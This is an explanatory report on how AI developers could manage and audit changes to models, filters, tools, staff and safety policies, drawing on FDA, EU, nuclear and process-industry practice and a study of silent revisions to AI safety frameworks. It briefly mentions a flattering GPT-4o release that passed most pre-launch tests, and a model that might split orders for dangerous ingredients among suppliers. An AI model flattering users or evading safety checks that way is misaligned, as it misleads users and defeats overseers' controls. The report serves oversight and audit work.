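McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer of medical devices in the United States generally needs a new marketing application if a software change could significantly alter the device's safety and effectiveness. This is awkward for a company that retrains its software regularly, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in an application. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying for each one.

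The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that it had barely altered the draft's list of required parts or the types of change a plan could cover, and that the most noteworthy difference was a broader title, which now took in all AI-enabled software and not just machine learning. The current version dates from August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

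- a description of the planned modifications;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them;
- an impact assessment, which considers what effects they could have.

In a plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the description might cover retraining on images from a new make of scanner. The protocol would fix the test scans and the lowest acceptable detection rate before retraining starts. The impact assessment might include the risk that the program improves on images from the new scanner but gets worse on those from the old one, so the protocol would have to test both. Using the program to look for tumours would be outside the plan, so the ordinary rule on new applications would apply.

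Under the nuclear rule, an operator can make almost any change without prior approval if its effects stay within the eight criteria, which works because engineers can usually calculate those effects. The FDA's plans cover only the changes the device manufacturer has described, and the manufacturer must test each one. The FDA's approach suits AI developers better because they can't calculate how a change will affect a model's behaviour, but they can test a specific kind of change the same way each time.

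### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems, those whose intended purpose could affect people's safety or rights. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the provider must show that such a system conforms to the Act before putting it on the market. A later change counts as a "substantial modification", and triggers a new assessment, if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that plans to retrain its system can therefore describe the retraining in the first assessment and avoid repeating it.

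This arrangement does not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because it depends on an assessment that the Act requires only for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Code of Practice has a rule on when they must update their model reports, but under that rule nobody approves a range of changes beforehand. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, would have to allow for the model's updates in its own assessment, which is difficult if the developer does not announce all of them.

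Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that any provider could adopt the Act's scheme voluntarily, but they point out that a change within the assessed range can still mislead users. For example, a doctor who has learnt where a diagnostic program often errs may rely on it for the wrong cases after it is retrained. Since notice of every update would overwhelm users, they propose telling users about a change only when its effect passes a set threshold.

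### An illustrative plan for an AI developer

The plan below and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a developer's risk assessment for a model relies on a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous chemistry. The board's safety committee approves this plan for updates to the filter.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | New training data, new weights or a new blocking threshold for the chemistry filter |
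| What must stay the same | The model's weights and tools, the customers who can use it, and the topics the filter blocks |
| Tests | Block all 3,000 dangerous requests in a set that the filter team cannot see; block no more than 1% of 10,000 harmless ones |
| Impact assessment | The filter could get worse at recognising rephrased, translated or very long requests, so the test set includes all of these |
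| Release | 5% of traffic for a day, with an automatic return to the old filter if the share of blocked requests leaves its normal range |
| Expiry | After 90 days, at the release of a new model or after a serious incident, whichever comes first |

An engineer retrains the filter because it keeps refusing homework questions. The new version passes both tests, so the engineer releases it that afternoon and completes the change record without consulting the committee.

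The next week, a product team wants to let the model place orders on suppliers' websites. The plan requires the tools to stay the same, so it doesn't cover this change, even if the filter passes every test again. The tests measure how the filter responds to written requests, not what the model might buy or whether it could split an order for dangerous ingredients among several suppliers. The change needs a full assessment before anyone switches the tool on.

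A perfect score on the dangerous requests is useful but limited evidence. A filter that misses a share *p* of such requests catches all 3,000 in the set with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. If it misses one in a thousand, that probability is about 5%, so a pass is fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower, at least for requests like those in the set. But if the engineer tries 20 candidate filters that each miss one in a thousand, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or use fresh requests each time.

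An auditor who came to check these two changes would ask for:

- the approved plan, with the dates on which it took effect and expires;
- results for every candidate filter, including those that failed;
- proof that the filter now serving customers is the version that passed, such as a matching digital fingerprint;
- logs showing that the model, its tools and its customers had not changed when the new filter went live;
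- the decision that the ordering tool was outside the plan, its full assessment, and the time at which the model first had access to it.

The failed results are the easiest of these to lose, because engineers have little reason to keep them once a later candidate passes.

### How well tests predict behaviour

Approving a range of changes in advance assumes that tests can predict how the system will behave after a change. For AI models, this is often doubtful. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning rapidly eroded a model's safeguards, even when the people doing it meant no harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o also did well on most of the tests OpenAI ran before launch.

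New capabilities are harder still, because nobody can write a fixed test for a skill they don't expect. Under the fifth nuclear criterion, a developer would have to seek permission for any change that could create a new type of accident. That would probably include every substantial round of post-training, because nobody could rule the possibility out.

Defenders of advance approval can reply that a range may be very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a mathematical version of this reply. Write θ for the model's current weights. Their method looks for a region *T* around θ such that, for every set of weights θ′ in *T*,

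E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ.

Here φ is a score for bad performance on an input *x* with correct answer *y*, E is the average over the kind of data the model originally handled, and δ is the highest average the developer will accept. In the experiments, φ was one minus the accuracy, so a δ of 0.1 would guarantee at least 90% accuracy on the earlier task. If an update would take the weights outside *T*, the method moves them to the nearest point inside. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training technique produced the update.

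The region could contain only θ itself, which would rule out any update. A developer that wants several guarantees has to stay where their regions overlap, so each new requirement tends to leave less room for improvement. The guarantee is also only probabilistic if the developer estimates the average from a limited sample. The researchers tested the method on tasks such as recognising images and classifying hate speech, which are very different from the open-ended work of a frontier model. Somebody also has to choose φ, so the method can't guard against a dangerous capability that nobody has thought to measure.

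An expiry date limits how long a developer relies on a range that was wrong from the start or has become wrong since, though it doesn't improve the tests. If the illustrative plan expired only when a new model came out, every 22 days, and the team updated the filter twice a week, one approval would cover about six updates. This is a modest saving, but the committee could renew the plan as part of the launch review. Deciding how long an approval should last raises much the same difficulty as deciding how long an audit finding stays valid.

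Advance approval works for filters, alarm thresholds and similar settings if the limits are narrow and each approval lasts only a short time, because the developer knows what the component is supposed to do and can test it directly. It mostly doesn't work for new tools, or for post-training beyond very small adjustments. Returning to an earlier version of a model is a good candidate for advance approval because the developer already knows how that version behaved, but only if the tools and filters around it haven't changed since.

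If the plan is narrow, product teams will also have a reason to ask for a wider range each time they have to wait for a full assessment. A device manufacturer has to persuade the FDA to widen its plan, but at an AI developer the people who decide may be on the company's own board. For a general-purpose model, the nearest substitute for the FDA is probably an auditor who compares successive versions of the plan and asks what evidence justified each extension.

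## Changes to safety policies, staff and responsibilities

A change review depends on people with the time and knowledge to do it, and on a written policy that sets out what they should look for. A company can alter both without changing any equipment or code.

### The fire at Hickson and Welch

On 21 September 1992, workers at the Hickson and Welch chemical works in Castleford, Yorkshire, were cleaning a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge when a fire broke out and killed five employees. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 guidance sheet also known as CHIS7, links the accident to a recent reorganisation. Inexperienced team leaders had organised the cleaning, and they reported to an overworked area manager.

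This weakness lay in who planned the job and how much time their manager had, so nobody could have found it by inspecting the vessel. HSE's investigators concluded that companies should assess how a restructuring affects workload, so that key people have enough time and cover to meet their responsibilities. The vacant engineering post at Flixborough had left a similar gap.

### Why reorganisations get less review

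HSE found that companies often analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to plant because people understand the effects less well and have no generally accepted method of assessing them. Brazier (2006), in *Managing the Risks of Change*, adds that many change systems in the process industry deal only with the technical side of plant and equipment, which makes them little help for a change such as merging two jobs. Yet Brazier points out that replacing one supervisor or manager can be a significant change for the whole organisation.

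The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), a guide from a professional body for the energy industry, gives further reasons. Managers may describe a change as a building relocation and not notice that it separates technicians from the team they work with. The harm can also take a long time to appear. A company that loses specialist engineers may manage well for two years, until an unusual fault occurs that only they understood. People who object to a reorganisation will therefore usually have no early proof of harm to give managers who demand it.

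The guide's first case is the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers and injured eight. A heat exchanger had become so cold that its metal was brittle, and it fractured when operators reintroduced warm oil. Between 1993 and 1998, Esso had cut the plant's supervisors and associated staff from 25 to 17 and its maintenance staff from 67 to 58. It had also moved all the plant's engineers to Melbourne, and it had not assessed the risks of any of these changes.

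The Royal Commission on the accident thought that a change review might have exposed weaknesses in the operators' knowledge and training, but it found the link with the explosion "hard to evaluate". The link is also hard to evaluate for BP's reorganisations before the Texas City explosion. The CSB found that BP had only informally assessed how leadership and organisational changes after its merger with Amoco would affect safety. These cases are good evidence of how a reorganisation can weaken safety, but they don't show how often it does, because investigators study the reorganisations that precede an explosion and not the many that no accident follows.

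It is unclear whether the American process safety rule covers staffing changes, because its list of changes doesn't include them. In a March 2009 memorandum, OSHA interpreted the rule as covering organisational changes that may affect process safety at the plant, including those resulting from mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts. On that reading, Esso's transfer of its engineers would have needed a review, but the appointment of a new finance director at head office probably wouldn't, unless the director cut the maintenance budget.

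### HSE's method

HSE recommends a three-step method, similar to the review of a plant change. The company first writes a procedure and makes an influential senior manager responsible for the reorganisation's safety. It also asks independent people to challenge the plan, because managers under pressure from budgets or a parent company find it hard to be objective.

The second step is to assess the risks, both of the new organisation and of the move to it. HSE suggests two complementary techniques. In mapping, the company lists everyone affected and all their tasks, including rare ones such as emergency duties, and traces each task to a person in the new organisation. This should reveal tasks that nobody has taken over and people who have taken on too many. In a scenario assessment, the company works through foreseeable emergencies to see whether the new organisation could handle them.

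In the third step, the company makes the change in phases and monitors it. HSE advises against cutting staff before the necessary safety actions are complete. It suggests tracking measures such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, starting before the reorganisation to give a baseline. Since the effects can be slow to appear, the company should review the change again six months to a year later and be prepared to reverse it.

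Suppose an AI developer disbands the central team that runs its capability evaluations and moves the members into product groups. Mapping responsibilities might reveal that nobody has taken over the secret test questions, or that only one departing engineer knows why a filter contains an odd workaround. The developer could also test the new organisation against a scenario such as a serious alert at 3 am during a launch. To meet a limit like OpenAI's 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm, the organisation needs somebody awake who can judge the alert. The developer could track overdue safety actions and the average time spent on a change review, starting a month or two before the move.

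A growing company reorganises often, and starting this exercise from scratch each time would be slow. HSE recommends keeping a standing register of people and their safety tasks, which nuclear operators must do by law. An auditor could use such a register to check Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to alignment work.

Nuclear operators in Britain also need consent for their largest reorganisations. In 2003, HSE described the licence condition as requiring operators to submit their most significant changes to the regulator before making them, with a documented case that they would keep risks under control during and after the change.

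### Counting unannounced changes

A safety framework also assigns responsibilities, so a developer can change who decides what by editing it. When Google DeepMind revised its framework, for example, it replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell from the framework who has to agree.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers disclose such changes. The study covers every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a total of 43 files, plus nine related documents. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that commit a developer to a practice, however weakly.

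Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of these:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or trigger;
- who has to act;
- how strongly the commitment binds, for example "will" or "may";
- what the developer discloses, or to whom;
- what must happen after a given result.

Rewording that keeps the same force doesn't count as a material change. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of it.

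Meta changed its framework's instruction for models in the high-risk category from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". It disclosed this plainly in its changelog, so Zhu coded the change as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It listed "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but did not mention that reviews may become less frequent, so that change was partially announced. OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling research and government access for outsiders, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this, so the change was silent.

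The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so neither rate applies to them. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes, with 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%.

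| Type of change | Number | Not identified, strict | Not identified, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
| All | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

"Relocated" means that the commitment remains only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Under the strict reading, developers were noticeably less open about weakenings than about strengthenings, a difference fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). Under the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears (p = 0.74). Developers therefore omitted weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to leave unclear what had changed if it was a weakening.

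Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half if 173 new commitments are included. Zhu counted a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened, but excluding those cases lowers the 75% only to 70%. It is fair to conclude that developers mostly loosen their existing promises while adding new ones, though the counts don't measure whether the new promises make up for the old ones.

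Longer explanations were not always more complete. Anthropic's account of its largest revision was more than 14,000 words long but did not identify 67% of the material changes under the strict reading. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of a smaller revision did not identify 48%, the lowest rate among the eight revisions. Accounts with more separate items tended to miss a smaller share of the changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

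The study's main weakness is that only one person judged the changes. Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. Versions of Claude, a language model whose developer is among the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and all the independent checks.

The models mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material, but agreed less on whether the developer had announced it. On that question, two models that coded a sample scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, which directly affects the strict rate. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate also depends on judgement, since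 it fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though every version of the coding leaves a large share of changes unidentified. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether companies in other industries describe their revisions any better. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The employees who write a changelog may simply want to describe the new measures they worked on.

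### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic's account of it runs to more than 14,000 words. Zhu traced 69 commitments in the old version and found that only nine had survived without a material change. Of the rest, the new version strengthened four and weakened, removed or relocated 56. It also added 26 commitments.

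| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of a model as capable as one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place | Delay development as needed, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Explained |
| Delete a model's weights in some circumstances | No equivalent | Covered by a general explanation |
| Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Risk report every three to six months | New schedule given, loss of the old trigger not mentioned |
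| Keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No equivalent | Not mentioned |
| Plan for independent validation, sample-based audits and expert attack tests of security | More general wording in a separate compliance document | Not mentioned |

The most important change is to the commitment to pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. It would then require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

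Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It wanted commitments that a single company would find difficult but achievable "in the current environment", while it continued to map the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. There is a good argument for this, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. Staff who know that a promise is unrealistic may also stop taking the rest of the policy seriously. And a modest promise that the company intends to keep is more useful to an auditor than an ambitious one it would abandon under pressure.

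The first objection to the change is that the new promise would rarely apply. Leading developers release models every few weeks, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor was close. The promise to pause would not apply in a tight race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

Other developers have also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Each clause is defensible by itself, but together they allow one company to lower its standards because another has lower ones.

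The timing is also open to criticism. Anthropic presented it as a virtue that it had changed the commitments before they became difficult to meet, but such commitments are useful mainly because they still bind when they become inconvenient. If a chemical plant raised the pressure limit on a vessel shortly before it expected to exceed the old one, an inspector would want to see new calculations for the vessel, not just an argument that competitors run at higher pressures.

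Anthropic's recent delay to its next major model shows that it is still willing to slow down, but the delay was voluntary, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

### What the law requires of a revision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to include a changelog with every update to their framework. The changelog must describe "how and why" the framework has changed and include a version number and a date. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

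The developer must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework or its own adherence to it. Examples include a serious incident, a material change in how it develops models, and safeguards that are becoming less effective. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the models the developer expects to build over the next year. It must also record any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment, and the reasons for them. An auditor should request that record as one of the first documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

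California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

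Neither law requires a developer to get outside agreement to a revision, as a British nuclear operator must for a major reorganisation. Nor must the developer list each commitment it has changed. It could comply with the Californian law by writing a persuasive case for updating its policy. In Zhu's data, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but there is no sign of improvement so far.

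Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, state whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. The simplest way to comply would be to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every deletion and insertion marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Zhu tested one of those redlines, for the move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries missed two of them under the strict reading. But a redline also marks every trivial edit and doesn't show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. A list and a redline together would be better than either alone, because readers could see what matters from the list and use the redline to check it for omissions. METR's sample framework already pairs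 a changelog with a line-by-line comparison.

METR's sample also requires a board-level risk committee and the company's assurance function, which includes internal audit, to approve each revision. This would resemble the approval step in a change review. But internal auditors who have approved a new rule may be reluctant to report later that it is inadequate. They could avoid this by checking that somebody had properly assessed the revision and leaving the decision on its content to the committee.

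### Which version to audit against

An auditor normally checks what a company does against what it has promised. As Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every earlier silent change as the new baseline. If Microsoft had held one discussion of its framework in the past year, for example, it would comply fully with the current text but would have missed a discussion that the previous version required. Only an auditor who has read both versions can report that Microsoft has lowered its standard.

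Auditors should compare the current safety policy with the version that the last audit examined, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss earlier changes. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the interim risk, and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. Version 3.0 then loosened the remaining commitment to pause training. An auditor who compared version 3.0 only with version 2.2 would see this change but miss the one made in version 2.0. A capability trigger needs a fixed starting point for the same reason.

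The auditor also has to know which version of the safety policy applied on which day. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. A release decision made on 1 April falls under version 3.0, but one made on 3 April falls under version 3.1.

Version numbers can't be trusted completely either. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but two changes to Meta's framework were material. One narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that merely match the most capable ones already available. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its separate compliance framework but left the changelog up, so the public can read what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it. An auditor should keep a dated copy of every document, with a digital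 fingerprint, and ask the company for any text it has withdrawn.

When a company weakens a safety commitment, the auditor can ask for the change record to see who proposed the change, what risks they considered and who approved it. If nobody assessed the risks, the change process failed, even if staff have followed the new text perfectly ever since. But a company may have good reasons to drop a test that turned out to be useless, and treating every weakening as a failure would discourage it from correcting mistakes.

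## How an auditor tests whether changes were reviewed

An auditor who knows about a change can ask for its record. It is harder to find the changes that nobody reviewed, because they often have no record. The auditor therefore needs a way to find changes that doesn't depend on the paperwork about them. An audit of change reviews usually goes through these steps:

1. Read the written procedure and judge whether it would work if people followed it.
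2. Compile a full list of the changes in the audit period.
3. Choose which of them to examine.
4. Trace each chosen change from proposal to close-out.
5. Interview the people involved.
6. Grade the findings and report them.

### Reading the procedure

OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), an archived instruction to American inspectors, turns the process safety rule into yes-or-no questions, and any "no" normally leads to a citation. On management of change, the inspector asks whether the employer's procedures require staff to address each of the rule's five matters, such as the technical basis and the authorisation, "prior to any change". The inspector also checks for time limits on temporary changes and for steps to return the process to normal afterwards.

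These questions keep inspectors consistent, but an employer could get a "yes" for a well-written document that nobody uses. OSHA therefore told inspectors to confirm the answers by looking at the site and talking to staff.

Audits in the process industries tend to find the same weaknesses. Laughland lists recommendations from five sites that ABB examined. The right-hand column lists ways an auditor could look for each weakness at an AI developer.

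| Weakness | Sites | Possible test at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| No clear definition of a change | Gas terminal, refinery | Describe the same ten changes to several engineers and see whether they agree on which need a review |
| Weak tracking of changes or open actions | Gas terminal, refinery, two chemical plants | Ask for every open action, with its owner and due date |
| No defined training or competence for people in the process, including approvers | Gas terminal, refinery, power station, one chemical plant | Compare the names on approvals with the list of people qualified on that date |
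| Temporary changes with no time limit, or at risk of running past it | Refinery, one chemical plant | Search the live systems for permissions and settings past their end dates |

The five sites are a small sample and may not be typical. Two had asked for a check themselves, insurers had raised concerns at two others, and the fifth had had a serious process safety incident. Auditors also notice a missing definition more easily than a poor decision, so the list probably gives too much weight to paperwork. But a missing definition is still a serious problem, because an auditor can't show that a change skipped a required review unless the procedure makes clear which changes require one.

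Laughland advised the power station to tour the plant and check its work orders to see whether staff were following the change procedure. A work order is an instruction to do a job, so it exists whether or not anyone reviewed the job first.

### The 20 missing records

Suppose an AI developer makes 400 changes to its production systems in three months, and 380 of them have change records. An auditor asks for the change records, picks 59 at random and finds that all of them are complete. Even reading all 380 records would tell the auditor nothing about the 20 changes that have none.

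The auditor should instead draw the sample from the deployment log, the automatic list of everything that went live, then look for each item's record. All 400 changes are in the log, so a sample of 59 is very likely to include at least one of the 20.

OSHA's inspectors looked for new or recently modified equipment on site and then asked for its records. At Texas City in early 2005, an auditor who started from the files might have found only a poor review of one trailer, while one who walked around the site would have seen nine more and asked about them. Zhu likewise started from the texts of the safety frameworks, since the developers' own accounts would have revealed none of the 118 silent changes.

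Changes without a record may also be among the most dangerous. Laughland searched a European database of 891 accident reports and found only four that explicitly involved management of change. In all four, staff had not used the change procedure. The entries are generally poor, so the true number is probably much higher, and the search can't show how often a completed review fails.

Tracing some items from the record to the log is also worthwhile because it can reveal changes that staff approved in one form and released in another. Nypro's engineers did something similar when they did their calculations for a straight pipe and then installed a bent one.

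The deployment log may be incomplete, since an engineer who edits a prompt directly on a live server may leave no entry in it. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to compare the developer's inventory of models with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. It also recommends checking the script that generates a list of who has access to a model. A script that generates a list of changes is also worth checking, because it could accidentally omit changes to one product or from the last week of the quarter.

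The list should cover more than the best-known product. A developer may also have internal research models, early versions for partners, and variants for particular customers, and any of these may have weaker safeguards than the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to look beyond the best-known product "portfolio blindness".

An auditor with two separate lists of changes can estimate how many are missing from the deployment log. Suppose the log contains 400 changes, and the auditor finds 200 changes by comparing daily copies of the live settings. If 190 of those 200 appear in the log, the log seems to include 95% of all changes, so the true total is about 400 / 0.95, or 421. This assumes that a change missing from one list is no more likely than other changes to be missing from the second. If somebody is hiding changes, that assumption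 is probably wrong and the true total is higher.

### How many changes to check

If a share *p* of all changes had no review, each change that the auditor picks at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of being a reviewed one. The probability that all *n* picks are reviewed changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one unreviewed change is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share without a review | 25 checked | 59 checked | 299 checked |
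|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one instance of a problem that affects a fraction *p* of changes, the auditor needs to sample at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) changes. If the problem is five times rarer, the auditor needs a sample about five times larger.

These figures are for a large population, where removing the changes already checked barely alters the proportion of unreviewed changes among the rest. In a population of 400 with 20 unreviewed changes, 55 picks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only four are unreviewed, the auditor needs 211 picks rather than the 299 needed in a large population.

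A sample of 59 works about as well for 400,000 changes as for 4,000, so a developer can't reasonably argue that it makes changes too quickly for an auditor to sample. The time spent on each item is a bigger constraint. If each item took five hours, as the NRC allows for one decision at a nuclear plant, 59 items would take 295 hours, which is more than the agency now spends on a site's whole engineering inspection. A sample of 299 would take almost 1,500 hours. An auditor can therefore detect widespread neglect with fairly little work, but showing that unreviewed changes are rare takes much more.

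If all 59 changes in a sample were reviewed, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% of all changes were unreviewed, but as many as 19 of the 400 changes could still be unreviewed. If one of the 59 was not reviewed, the share of unreviewed changes overall could plausibly be as high as 8%, and the auditor should find out how that change went ahead without review before drawing a larger sample.

The formula also treats every change as equally important. A random sample of 59 out of 400 has only a 15% chance of including any particular change. That would be a poor chance of finding the one change that switched off a chemistry filter for a weekend. The auditor should therefore examine all of the riskiest changes, such as:

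- new models and major rounds of post-training;
- anything that loosened a safeguard;
- new tools or network access for a model;
- emergency changes and extensions of temporary ones.

The auditor can sample the remaining changes at random. This sample is still necessary because the developer's own screeners decided which changes were low-risk. If it includes a "bug fix" that gave a model access to customers' email, the auditor has found both a fault in the screening and a missing assessment.

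### Tracing a change

OSHA's instruction uses a valve replacement to show how far the effects of a small change can spread. A maintenance worker finds a valve that no longer meets the code, and the manufacturer has stopped making that type. The plant has to choose a different type, which may require new operating steps, training, a safety review before start-up and an updated hazard analysis. OSHA counts 11 parts of the process safety rule that the replacement can affect. Inspectors would check a representative number of them, routinely including the operating procedures, the hazard analysis and the training.

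When an AI developer updates a filter, the equivalent checks might be whether the model's risk assessment still describes the old one, whether the alarm thresholds have changed, and whether on-call staff know how to restore the previous version.

The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to trace recent or high-risk changes from end to end. They should find an approved change record, the matching versions of the code, data and settings, and test results that compare the new version with the old. The release should also match what the approver agreed to.

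Digital fingerprints make this last comparison easy. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Suppose a manager approved version 41 of a filter at 10 a.m., and the log shows that version 42 went live at 3 p.m. The engineer explains that version 42 only corrects a spelling mistake in the list of blocked terms. The explanation may be true and the change harmless, but the approval doesn't cover version 42, and the auditor should compare the two files before accepting the explanation.

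Each kind of change leaves its own evidence:

| Change | Source of the full list | Evidence of a review |
|---|---|---|
| New model or post-training | Training-run register, checked against records of computing use | Approval before the run; evaluations of the exact weights released |
| System prompt | The prompt's edit history and copies of the live prompt | A second person's approval of the exact text |
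| Filter | Log of versions and blocking thresholds | Test results for that version and for rejected candidates |
| Tools and network access | History of permissions and network settings | An assessment that covers the tool; an end date for temporary access |
| Serving software | Deployment log | The screening decision; output checks before and after |
| Safety policy | Dated copies of every version | A risk assessment and approval for each weakened commitment |
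| Staff and responsibilities | Personnel records and the list of who may approve what | A named successor; a handover of open actions |

Comparing evaluation dates with release dates is one of the quickest tests. OpenAI, for example, was still changing GPT-6.2 a few days before launch. If a capability evaluation ended a week before launch, an auditor would compare the fingerprint of the evaluated weights with that of the released weights. If the fingerprints match, the late changes were elsewhere, perhaps in the prompt or the filters, and the auditor should look for reviews of those changes. If they differ, staff evaluated a different model from the one customers received.

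### Was the assessment real?

A complete record doesn't prove that anyone thought about the change before making it, because somebody may have written the assessment afterwards to complete the file. Language models have made this easier, since they can produce a fluent risk assessment in seconds. Drafting with a model is not wrong in itself, but an auditor can no longer treat length and polish as signs of effort.

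The document's edit history is better evidence of when it was written than the date at the top, because an engineer can create an empty record before the release and fill it in a month later. The auditor also needs to know which clock supplied a date. In Git, the most widely used version-control program, the date on a change comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. The time the company's server received the change is harder to fake.

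An assessment written late may include things that nobody could have known on its stated date, such as a test that finished after the release or the name of a team that didn't exist yet. Staff also tend to create late records in batches. If they created 30 of the 380 records in the week after the auditor announced the visit, the auditor should read all 30.

An auditor can also look for evidence outside the change record that the work was done. A capability evaluation uses computing time, so the developer's computing records should show a job on the right weights on the right day. People who disagree about a change usually leave messages or comments. An approval 40 seconds after an engineer submitted a 12-page assessment suggests that the approver didn't read it, although the two may have discussed it beforehand.

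An auditor can also check whether reviews ever have any effect. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking for documented cases in which the safety framework halted or materially altered a decision. It also suggests checking whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns recorded in the minutes of the board or risk committee. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra would satisfy the first test.

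The same question is useful for ordinary changes. Suppose that competent reviewers would send back 2% of proposals. In 380 reviews, they would send back seven or eight, and the chance that they would send back none is 0.98³⁸⁰, or about one in 2,000. A file with no refusals, conditions or revisions is therefore suspicious. There may be an innocent explanation, such as engineers withdrawing weak proposals after an informal chat, so the auditor should ask before drawing a conclusion.

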